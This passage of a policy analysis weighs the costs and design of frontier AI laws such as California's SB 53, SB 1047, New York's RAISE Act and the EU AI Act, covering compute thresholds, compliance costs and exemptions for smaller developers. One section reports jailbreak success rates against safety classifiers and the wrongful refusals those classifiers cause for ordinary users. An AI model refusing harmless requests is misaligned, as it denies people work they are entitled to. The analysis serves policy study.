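Their description of the email is therefore fair, but they are wrong about the total burden. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, thought the quarterly schedule too heavy and asked for reports once or twice a year, with 60 days to answer questions. The broader point still holds, because at a hypothetical $200 an hour, 5,000 hours would cost the whole industry $1 million a year.

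SB 53 probably costs more than that, because lawyers have to check each commitment and the company has to keep records showing that it honored them. If ten large developers each spent 3,000 hours a year that they would not have spent voluntarily, at $250 an hour, the cost would be $750,000 per company and $7.5 million in total. For a company just above the $500 million revenue line, $750,000 is about 0.15% of revenue.

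The larger costs arise when the reporting requirement changes a company's decisions. In March 2025 Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and published the model card weeks later. If SB 53 had been in force and the model had exceeded the threshold, Google would have had to publish the report before releasing the model. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue delays a model by one week to finish its report, and the model would have raised revenue by 5%. The delay costs the developer about $19 million, or 25 times the estimated cost of the paperwork. Some of that money would go to competitors, so society would lose less than the developer would.

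A well-organized developer can avoid most delays by writing the report while it tests the model. Some loss of flexibility is harder to avoid. For example, an engineer who finds a cheaper, equally effective safeguard may have to wait while lawyers decide whether the framework allows it.

### Are the published documents any good?

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose about their models. In the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues found that the average score had fallen to about 40 out of 100, from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed some questions and added companies, so part of the fall may not reflect a change in behavior.

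That edition appeared in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. It provides a baseline and evidence that voluntary openness can decline, but it can't show whether the law works. The index also rewards disclosure itself, so a company could score well while publishing evidence of poor safety.

Companies were least open about their training data, their computing power, and how people used their models after release. SB 53 would do little to raise their scores in these areas. Bommasani and colleagues had named four areas where the public lacked information: how companies acquire data, their safety and security practices, their testing before release, and their models' effects after release. SB 53's publication duties mainly cover safety practices and testing. A separate California law requires documentation about training data.

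SB 53 makes companies' safety frameworks binding. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most companies did not state in numbers how much risk they would accept, or specify which capabilities would make them pause development.

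The criteria are demanding, so a low score doesn't prove that a company is careless. But a company could score 52% by combining the best practices already in the 12 frameworks. Publication therefore makes it possible for companies to improve a good deal by copying one another. They did not do so while publication was voluntary, and SB 53 does not require them to.

### Evidence from mines, water, restaurants and surgery

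Disclosure laws in other industries have a mixed record. The closest parallel to SB 53 is a rule that made companies republish public information. Since 2010, American mine owners that file reports with the SEC have had to include their mines' safety records, which a federal agency was already publishing. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these mines with mines whose owners did not file with the SEC. Injuries fell by 13% and safety citations by 11%, while output per worker fell by about 0.9%.

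This suggests that a disclosure mandate can have an effect even when companies already publish the same facts, because the information reaches people who can pressure managers, and that the main cost comes from changing operations. But investors could compare injury counts across mines, and frontier developers publish nothing so uniform.

Mandatory disclosure also succeeded with drinking water. In 1998, federal rules began requiring larger American water suppliers to mail customers an annual report on contamination. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) estimated that the mailing requirement reduced violations of water standards by 30% to 44% among suppliers in Massachusetts. Regulators had already set legal limits for each contaminant, so customers could see whether their supplier had exceeded one, whereas SB 53 lets companies set their own limits.

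Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades, the most famous success credited to information disclosure, may not have worked. The county began making restaurants display the grades in 1998, and Jin and Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined the case with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) and found that a salmonella outbreak had raised illness in Southern California before the grades appeared, so illness would have fallen anyway. They found no convincing evidence that the grades improved public health.

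Disclosure can also do harm when people adjust their behavior to look good. New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery in the early 1990s. According to *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003), doctors and hospitals responded by choosing healthier patients, and sicker patients had worse outcomes. An AI developer that must publish test results could similarly choose tests that its models are likely to pass.

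Ben-Shahar and Schneider argued in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that disclosure laws usually fail because ordinary people don't read the documents or can't use them. This is less of a problem for safety frameworks because, as the Midas Project's complaint showed, their audience is a small group of specialists and journalists. The water and restaurant cases suggest a different weakness in SB 53, which doesn't give readers a reliable measure or a standard to compare it with. Publication works best when readers have both.

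### The balance if AI risk is negligible

The short model report is close to a no-regret measure. Telling customers what a model is for and what restrictions apply takes very little effort, and it helps them even if no model ever becomes dangerous.

The safety framework is harder to justify on those terms, because it deals almost entirely with catastrophic risk. Its main side benefit is better security for model weights, which are valuable even if the model is harmless. On the invented figures, the framework and the fuller reports would need to prevent about one $7.5 million theft a year across the industry to cover their cost, not counting any delays. They might, but companies already have strong reasons to protect their weights, so the framework duty is better described as low-regret.

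### Will companies promise less?

One objection to penalizing companies for breaking their published commitments is that they can protect themselves by promising less. This objection is more serious for SB 53 than for most safety laws, because the act enforces whatever a company chooses to write and sets almost no minimum. Bullock and Arnold raised a similar concern about tying whistleblower protection to company policy.

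A company can make fewer commitments and still improve safety if it keeps more of them. Suppose it makes ten voluntary commitments and keeps six, then replaces them with eight binding ones and keeps seven. The public is better off with the shorter list, unless the company dropped the commitments that mattered most.

Anthropic appears to have dropped an important safety commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, published in 2023, the company pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

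The timing fits the objection, since SB 53 had taken effect eight weeks earlier. A cautious lawyer would also want to remove a pledge to pause. The new version introduced "Frontier Safety Roadmaps" and "Risk Reports", so Anthropic did not simply publish less, but a company can miss a roadmap goal more easily than it can break a pledge to pause.

Other evidence suggests that competition is the more likely cause. The new condition depends on Anthropic's position relative to its rivals and has no obvious connection to legal liability. OpenAI made a comparable change in April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law, reserving the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without similar protection. The penalty is also too small to explain much. A company with $500 million in annual revenue earns $1 million in less than 18 hours, and Anthropic is far larger than that.

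Keeping the pledge probably carried little legal risk anyway. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53's requirements, and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If the two are legally separate, breaking the voluntary pledge would not violate the duty to follow a published framework. The ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk would still apply to both.

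The change to the pledge is therefore weak evidence that SB 53 makes companies promise less. Anthropic's use of two documents is a better reason for concern, whatever its motives. If other developers do the same, their enforceable documents may contain only commitments they are certain to keep, while the ambitious ones stay in policies they can abandon without penalty. Comparing each company's binding and voluntary documents over several years would show whether this is happening.

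A legal minimum would address the problem better than higher penalties, which would give companies a stronger reason to keep difficult commitments out of the binding document. Legislators could require every framework to name the capabilities that trigger extra safeguards and the tests that a model must pass before release, as the EU Code partly does. This would limit how far a company could weaken its promises, but it would also cost more and move the law closer to the prescriptive regulation that its supporters wanted to postpone.

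## Rules that reach models that do not need them

The more a rule requires for each model, the more it matters which models it covers. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act all select models by the number of operations used to train them. That number does not measure whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a network, so some covered models will pose no relevant danger. Applying a rule to these models is over-inclusion, and the money spent on compliance improves safety little or not at all.

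### The cost of over-inclusion

The waste equals the number of models covered, multiplied by the share of them that pose no relevant danger, multiplied by the rule's cost per model.

In a hypothetical example, a rule covers 20 models, 15 of which are harmless. Requiring a $20,000 report on each model would waste $300,000 on the harmless ones, while requiring a $1 million evaluation of each would waste $15 million.

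Suppose regulators could build a more accurate threshold that would cover only 5 harmless models but cost $2 million to run. It would save $0.2 million on the reports and $10 million on the evaluations, so it would be worth the cost only for the evaluations. An inaccurate threshold is therefore acceptable for cheap disclosure duties but not for costly safeguards.

The formula overstates the waste, because nobody knows in advance which 15 models are harmless and an evaluation that finds nothing gives some reassurance. But the formula leaves out regulators' time. Ball and Ramakrishnan, whose paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) is the fullest critique of these thresholds, warn that a broad rule diverts regulators from the most worrying systems. Governments employ few people who can assess a frontier model, so time spent on harmless models leaves less for those systems.

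If AI risk is negligible, all 20 models are harmless, and the $0.4 million spent on reports and the $20 million spent on evaluations are wasted, however carefully the legislature chose which models to cover. A sceptic's loss therefore depends only on the number of models covered and the cost per model.

### Why training compute misses in both directions

Legislators have practical reasons for using training compute to decide which models a rule covers. A developer can estimate it before training starts, while there is still time to prepare, and the operators of large computing facilities can sometimes check the figure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so the burden on the industry is small.

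According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, supporters of SB 1047 chose the threshold of 10^26 operations as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4, and no research had found that models above it were especially likely to cause a catastrophe.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP already covers some models that are unlikely threats. By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, had identified 33 models that it estimated were above the threshold, and 22 more that it could not rule out. The 33 include GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and a model built by the Saudi oil company Aramco. They also include the video generators Sora and Veo, although Epoch AI labels those estimates speculative. Video generators may call for rules about faked footage, but they are unlikely to provide advice on pathogens.

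A compute threshold can also miss capable models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Models of this kind do better with more inference compute, the computing power used to produce an answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, and Epoch AI thinks it was probably below even the lower European threshold.

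*Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the legal thresholds in use and found none that imposes a duty based on inference compute. It also lists three other ways to get frontier capabilities from a training run below the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, and enlarging an existing model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

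Even counting the operations is difficult. Developers now use AI models to generate training data for other models, and a law has to specify whether the computing used to generate that data counts. It also has to specify how to count training runs that fail and restart. Two states with the same threshold could set different counting rules and so cover different models. A developer near the threshold would have reason to prefer whichever method exempts it.

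Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training compute should not be used alone. They say that if legislators use it at all, it may work best as an easy-to-apply first filter for deciding who deserves a closer look.

### SB 1047 and the $6 million model

The vetoed SB 1047 would have placed heavier duties on developers of models above a compute threshold. It would have required them to have safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid critical harms. The Attorney General could have sought damages if a developer failed to take that care and harm followed.

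California's SB 1047 originally applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Critics objected that computing gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold would eventually cover many ordinary models. Legislators therefore also required that the training computation cost at least $100 million. The bill would also have covered outside companies that spent $10 million or more modifying a covered model, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

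The cost condition accounts for falling prices. If the price of computing halves, a training run that cost $120 million now costs $60 million, and the law no longer covers it. But the model is just as capable as before, so the amendment reduced over-inclusion by exempting more models that might be dangerous.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom argued that the bill covered both too little and too much. He warned that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous or worse. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used the system for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

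A legislature would have to widen the law to meet Newsom's first complaint and narrow it to meet his second. It could do both only with a better measure of danger, which Newsom did not offer in his message. He asked for rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and he agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

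About three months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that performed about as well as leading American models on many standard tests. DeepSeek's technical report put V3's training cost at $5.576 million, about one-eighteenth of SB 1047's threshold.

That figure is 2.788 million hours of chip time multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips, so a new company with $6 million could not have built V3.

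The omissions are a much weaker defense of the threshold. SB 1047 also counted only the computing cost of training, so the two figures measure roughly the same thing. Even if the omitted experiments had used nine times as much computing as the final run, the total would have been about $56 million, still well below the threshold. The final run used about 3 × 10^24 operations, which is also below the European threshold.

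V3 supports Newsom's first complaint, though imperfectly. It was a very large general-purpose model, whereas he described small, specialized ones. A high score on standard tests also does not show that a model is dangerous. But V3 showed that training cost had become a poor guide to capability, which is a problem for a law that uses capability as a sign of danger.

SB 53 later kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but replaced the training-cost condition with a revenue test for its heavier duties. Over-inclusion is easier to defend under SB 53 because the developer of a harmless model mainly has to publish documents, whereas SB 1047 would have imposed a legal duty of care. But lighter duties do nothing about dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

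### How many models will cross the lines

xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The forecast ranges from 10 to 80 models for 2027 and from 61 to 528 for 2030, depending mainly on how much companies invest and how many compete near the frontier.

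The central forecast assumes that the computing used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold each year, or about tenfold every 18 months. In 18 months, a threshold that only the largest run can reach today will therefore cover runs a tenth the size of the largest one then.

The same rate gives a rough projection for the European threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI counted 33 models above that threshold in mid-2025, close to its forecast for 10^26 eighteen months later. If that lag persists, its 2030 forecast for 10^26 implies roughly 200 models above 10^25 by mid-2028. This extrapolation is probably a little high, because the number of models released each year is also growing.

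These totals may understate how many models a regulator would have to oversee, because the forecasts include only notable models and count a base model and its later variants as one. For example, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as a single model because the company built R1 from V3. A law that counted each released variant separately would cover more models.

Suppose 235 models are above the threshold in 2030 and only the newest 20 pose a serious danger. A $20,000 report on each of the other 215 would waste $4.3 million, and a $1 million evaluation of each would waste $215 million. Epoch AI concludes that a regulator must either raise the threshold over time or be able to handle a large number of models.

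Raising a compute threshold is sensible if danger comes mainly from whichever models are most advanced at the time. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen in 2026 can still do so in 2030, when it may be far behind the frontier and much cheaper to run. The safety of old models depends on whether defences such as vaccines and software patches have caught up, which a compute threshold does not measure.

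### What an unnecessary safeguard costs

Technical safeguards can impose a burden every time someone uses a model. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are a good example because the company has published figures for two versions. These classifiers are additional AI systems that screen requests and answers for dangerous material, such as instructions for making chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

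Anthropic reported in early 2025 that the first version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks in its automated tests from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate for user requests by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026 the company described a later version that needed only about 1% more computing and refused about 0.05% of requests.

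Consider a model that costs $100 million a year to run and receives a billion requests. If nearly all of those requests are harmless, the two versions compare as follows:

| | Added computing cost per year | Requests wrongly refused per year |
|---|---|---|
| First version | $23.7 million | 3.8 million |
| Later version | $1 million | 0.5 million |

Either drawback may be well worth accepting for a model that could otherwise help build a weapon, but society gets nothing in return if the model lacks that ability. Many of the people refused would probably be biology students, doctors and researchers asking ordinary questions.

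Running the first version of the classifier on the 15 harmless models in the earlier example would waste about $356 million a year in computing, compared with $15 million for the later version. Switching to the later version would save more than keeping the first one and setting a threshold that excluded 14 of the 15 harmless models.

Anthropic took about a year to develop a much cheaper classifier than its 2025 design. If a law had required the 2025 design, developers might have had to keep using it after the cheaper one existed. For this reason, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with general principles and making the rules more specific as regulators learn which practices work. Winter and Bullock also warn that regulatory regimes tend to be harder to change than people expect. The American transparency laws avoid the problem because they don't prescribe any classifier.

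### Exemptions for models that turn out to be safe

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but it lets the developer contest this. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can argue that, exceptionally, the model does not pose such a risk because of its particular characteristics. The Commission then accepts or rejects the argument.

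The Act can also correct the opposite error, in which the numerical thresholds miss a risky model. The Commission may consider other evidence about a model, including its results on capability tests, the size of its training data and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to risky models below the thresholds too, as Bommasani and colleagues note with approval.

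This procedure is most useful when the duty it avoids is expensive. If preparing the case costs $100,000, a developer would pay that to avoid a $1 million evaluation but not to avoid a $20,000 report. The evidence may also be hard to produce. The maker of a video generator can easily explain why its model won't give advice on pathogens, while the maker of a general language model may have to run most of the tests it hoped to avoid.

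The Code of Practice, as Kodama and Chen describe it, exempts "similarly safe or safer" models from external evaluation. Suppose a company releases a large model and then four smaller versions that qualify, and each external evaluation costs $1 million. Evaluating only the large model saves $4 million.

A company that stands to save that much has a strong reason to judge two models similar. Risk could also build up gradually, since ten updates could each be nearly as safe as the one before, yet leave the last considerably more dangerous than the first. The company would therefore need to compare every update with a model that had gone through a full assessment, not with the previous update. The exemption also does nothing for a developer's first model, however harmless it is.

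### Capability triggers and if-then rules

A law could apply to any model that scores above a certain level on a test of dangerous abilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities, regardless of training compute. This would match the rule to the danger much more closely.

A capability trigger saves money only when testing for the capability costs much less than the duty that follows. If the costly part of the rule is a $1 million evaluation, and only that evaluation can show which models need one, all 20 developers still have to pay for it.

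A cheap preliminary test could reduce this waste. Suppose that a $50,000 test correctly clears 12 of the 15 harmless models and sends the other 3, along with the 5 dangerous ones, to a full evaluation. Testing all 20 costs $1 million and evaluating 8 costs $8 million, for a total of $9 million instead of $20 million. The amount wasted on harmless models falls from $15 million to $3.75 million. But if the preliminary test clears a dangerous model, the resulting harm could far exceed the $11 million saved.

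Timing is another problem, because a developer can measure a model's capabilities only once the model exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. They also argue that the main value of frontier regulation, at least for now, is helping society find out which properties are dangerous. A rule that applies only after somebody has identified the danger cannot help society find it.

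*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead defines frontier AI by general ability. A system qualifies if its performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. This definition moves with the technology, so nobody has to revise a number. However, it excludes older models even if they are still dangerous, and includes leading models even if they are harmless. The choice of tests would also matter a great deal to companies near the boundary. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that regulators tend to prefer measures such as computing power, revenue and spending.

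An if-then rule requires a particular safeguard only when a model has a particular ability. For example, if a model can substantially help a beginner make a pathogen, the developer must screen requests with a classifier and protect the model's weights to a stated standard. A harmless model would never trigger the rule, so in principle the over-inclusion disappears. Several companies' safety frameworks already contain such commitments, which SB 53 makes enforceable.

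Tests often can't settle whether a model has a dangerous ability. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections, including classifiers, to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model could give dangerous help with weapons, but it could no longer rule that out. An if-then rule written this cautiously will cover some harmless models in order to avoid missing dangerous ones that a rule requiring proof would miss.

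The wording of the condition can cause just as much trouble, as it did in OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project. An if-then rule also cannot cover a danger that nobody has thought to list.

Even so, if-then rules are the best way to impose expensive safeguards, because the alternative is to impose them on every large model. A legislature can reduce the damage from uncertain tests by letting a developer remove a safeguard, such as a classifier, only once further testing shows that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

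### Thresholds that an agency can change

Legislators could also let an agency adjust the threshold as the technology changes. The EU AI Act gives the Commission this power over its 10^25 FLOP threshold. California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change SB 53's definitions.

An agency that can change only the value of a compute threshold will still have trouble. Raising it tenfold excludes many older models, but also more small, capable ones like o1-mini. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want governments to be able to replace the measure itself, for example by switching from training compute to test results or the number of users.

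Such flexibility requires an agency that understands the technology, and it makes the law less predictable for companies planning a training run. For a sceptic, it is both useful and risky, because an agency could exempt harmless models or lower the threshold and cover hundreds more. A legislature could limit that risk by letting the agency raise the threshold on its own but requiring a vote to lower it. The response would then be slower if a small model did prove dangerous.

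### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would trigger regulation by a property of the company, such as its total yearly spending on AI research and development. By their count, only five to ten American firms develop frontier systems. A company-based law would cover o1-mini automatically because OpenAI made it. It could also address dangers that aren't tied to any one model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or leaking a secret training method.

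This approach suits duties that a company performs once. Whistleblower protection applies to a workforce, and a developer writes one safety framework whether it has one model or ten, so the number of harmless models has little effect on the cost. SB 53 already works partly this way, since training one model above the threshold brings the whole company under the law.

A company-based law is a bad fit for duties that apply to each model. A large developer may release minor products, such as translation tools and speech recognizers, alongside its frontier systems. Requiring a $1 million evaluation of every release would create the waste that a company-based law is supposed to avoid. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some requirements should still depend on a model's properties.

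Bommasani and colleagues are wary of general measures of company size. They point out that DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI are small by some conventional standards, such as number of employees, while a headcount threshold could cover a huge manufacturer that is only experimenting with AI.

A threshold based on AI spending addresses much of this criticism. It could count the research, salaries and chips missing from DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure, so it might cover DeepSeek even though V3's final training run was cheap. Like any threshold aimed at large developers, it would still miss a small group that fine-tuned a published model for a dangerous purpose, but a disclosure duty would be unlikely to stop such a group anyway.

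## Costs for smaller developers

Lawmakers spare small companies because much of the cost of obeying a law is fixed. A company has to study the law, write a safety framework and set up a way to report incidents whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

If compliance cost every developer $1 million a year, a start-up with annual revenue of $5 million would spend 20% of its revenue on compliance, while a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.005%. The start-up's share would be 4,000 times larger. That money would otherwise pay for nearly two engineers at Anthropic's median salary.

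A company with only $5 million to spend could not train a frontier model, though. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of a 10^26-operation training run at about $100 million. A start-up that crosses the American compute threshold has therefore raised far more money than its revenue suggests. If it spends $200 million of its investors' money a year, $1 million is 0.5% of its budget. The 20% figure could apply if a law reached ordinary start-ups through careless drafting or indirectly.

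### Estimates of the cost

There is no reliable estimate of what SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU Code of Practice costs a developer. Most published figures come from organizations with a position on regulation and concern earlier drafts or different laws.

The California Senate Rules Committee's (2025) official analysis of SB 53 gives costs for the state but not for companies. The committee reported that the Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on eight staff, and that planning CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster, would cost $2.5 million. The department's estimate is doubtful because it includes reviewing incident reports, a job that the final act gave to the Office of Emergency Services.

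Will Rinehart of AEI, who opposed New York's RAISE Act, asked several leading chatbots to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply (*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, 2025). Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 for each later year. At $250 an hour, the first year would cost roughly $270,000 to $700,000. But the chatbots read the June 2025 version of the bill, which was stricter than the law that takes effect in January. By Rinehart's account, that version also required outside audits and prohibited the release of unreasonably risky models.

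The method is also weak. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) had already applied it to the Commerce Department's abandoned reporting rule, for which the official estimate works out to 333 hours per company. Claude estimated 1,140 hours for the first year, Grok 380 and ChatGPT 280. Rinehart concluded that officials systematically underestimate such costs, but ChatGPT's estimate was below the official figure. The fourfold spread is unsurprising, since there was no data on real companies complying with the rule.

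Rinehart has better support for his distrust of the official numbers. He cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review that found one federal paperwork estimate was as much as $270 million too low and another was more than 12 million hours too high. He also notes that small companies often have to hire outside specialists. California's economists estimated that a privacy risk assessment would take 120 hours at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. At the $148 an hour that consultants charge, the same work costs $17,760.

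The most detailed European estimate is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society is a think tank that wanted stricter rules than negotiators were then considering, so it had an interest in showing that compliance was cheap. It costed the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, not the later Code, and assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for at least three months, paid San Francisco salaries, and would fail its first external evaluation. Adding up its figures for evaluation, documentation and quality management gives these totals:

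| Operations used in training | Investment per model | Compliance cost per model | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society called these costs negligible. In its figures, fixed costs fall much more heavily on smaller projects. The largest model in the table takes 33 times the investment of the smallest, but its compliance cost is only 72% higher. As a share of investment, the compliance cost is about 19 times higher for the smallest model.

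The shares are low partly because "investment" includes buying all the chips, which a developer can use again. By contrast, DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million for V3 assumed rented chips. A compliance bill of €0.82 million would be about 15% of that figure. Both ways of calculating the share are valid, but a critic of regulation could cite the higher percentage and a supporter the lower one.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats two estimates that often appear in arguments about the EU Act. By these estimates, compliance could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost, or as much as €400,000 for some types of system. Both describe products built with AI, such as software that screens job applicants, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of training a frontier model.

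In January 2026, the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot measure that would create a state commission to oversee certain frontier AI companies. It expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly paid for by fees, assessments and penalties, but called the effect on companies' investment decisions "uncertain".

### Who is exempt

In July 2025, a committee of the California State Assembly added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". By September, lawmakers had raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to a later Assembly analysis.

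A frontier developer below that line is exempt from the requirements for a safety framework, summaries of risk assessments and an anonymous internal channel for employees' concerns, but the act's other duties still apply. The bill's sponsors therefore exaggerated slightly when they told the California Senate Rules Committee that it would impose "no burden on smaller companies". However, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that analysts thought only a few models had crossed the compute threshold, so very few small companies can have the remaining duties.

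New York originally used computing to decide which developers were large, but its 2026 amendment adopted California's revenue threshold instead, according to Morrison Foerster. The law also exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). It does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The choice of exemption matters more in Illinois, where SB 315 requires annual audits, because an auditor's fee is unlikely to fall in proportion to the client's revenue.

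The European system has no equivalent revenue threshold, so a developer of any size normally has systemic-risk duties if it trains a model above the compute threshold. Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimates that these duties affect 5 to 15 companies worldwide. The Code's other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all developers of general-purpose models.

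Europe mainly offers small companies help with compliance. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) describes the support in the AI Act, which includes training, dedicated channels for questions, and priority access to "regulatory sandboxes" (supervised programs for testing products). The Commission also runs a service desk and is due to supply standard templates. Templates can cut the fixed cost of compliance, since filling in a form takes fewer hours of a lawyer's time than designing a document.

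Companies that modify someone else's model may become "providers" with their own duties under the AI Act, as Future of Life Institute's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* warns. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, this generally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* had earlier proposed a threshold of 15%, arguing that this much fine-tuning would cost over $15 million, which only large organizations could afford.

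That sum applies to a model trained with 10^26 operations. For a model at the European threshold of 10^25 operations, 15% would cost about $1.5 million, which many funded start-ups could afford. The Commission's one-third threshold would come to about $3.3 million.

SB 53 more clearly protects companies that modify existing models. Fine-tuning counts towards a model's computing total, but a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing to meet the threshold. A start-up that spends $50,000 adapting a huge published model is therefore not covered.

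### Costs that reach exempt companies

A law can raise costs for an exempt company through the company's contracts. For example, a start-up might sell hospitals a scheduling assistant built on a large developer's model. The developer may have to report an incident to New York within 72 hours, so it could require the start-up to keep detailed logs and report any suspicious behavior within a day. A hospital worried about the same rules might ask for an outside test of the product.

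No official estimate would include these costs, because the law does not require the start-up to do anything. They could still exceed the direct costs. If 5,000 start-ups each spent $2,000 a year on such terms, the total would be $10 million, compared with the $7.5 million assumed earlier for the publication duties of ten large developers. Nobody has measured these costs. Suppliers already restrict how customers use their models, so only the cost of additional terms counts.

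The current state laws create less of this pressure than SB 1047 would have. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on model developers, whereas SB 1047 also covered computing providers and auditors. Under that bill, operators of large computing clusters would have had to assess whether customers intended to train a covered model. A start-up renting chips might have had to answer the operators' questions even if its own model was far too small to be covered.

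Differing state laws add another cost because a company needs legal advice on each one. If that advice costs $20,000 per state, rules in ten states would cost the $5 million start-up $200,000, or 4% of its revenue, even if none of the rules applied to it. Winter and Bullock support state transparency laws only if their requirements are similar enough to avoid a costly patchwork. New York copied most of California's definitions, which helps, although some of its duties still differ. California's SB 53 also stops cities and counties from adding their own frontier AI rules, and it lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate federal incident-reporting rules that companies can follow instead of the state's.

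Small companies may also hesitate to grow if they cannot tell what the law will require when they reach its threshold. SB 53 gives some notice, because a developer's status depends on its revenue in the previous calendar year. A company that first passes $500 million in 2027 takes on the extra duties in 2028. But it cannot be sure the threshold will stay the same, because the state reviews the law's definitions every year and lawmakers changed the threshold fivefold in one summer.

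Open-weight developers, who publish their models' weights for anyone to download, cannot withdraw a model or watch what its users do, so a duty to control later misuse would be much harder for them to meet than for a company that sells access over the internet. Start-ups that build on free models would also suffer if developers stopped publishing them. SB 53 avoids most of this problem because it does not make developers liable for what users do, though a large developer must still complete its report before publishing the weights.

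Informal pressure can matter as much as law in open-source work. *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026) considers the possibility that independent researchers may have to follow a voluntary energy-reporting standard to take part if conferences, funders or the sites that host models adopt it. It argues that transparency can help smaller groups, since the largest companies already measure their energy use for their own purposes. Publishing safety documents could help in a similar way, for example by letting a start-up read Anthropic's framework before writing its own.

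### Staying below the line

An exemption for smaller developers can give companies a reason to stay small. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that some observers fear a "regulatory cliff", where developers train models using just under 10^26 operations or arrange their business to keep revenue under $500 million.

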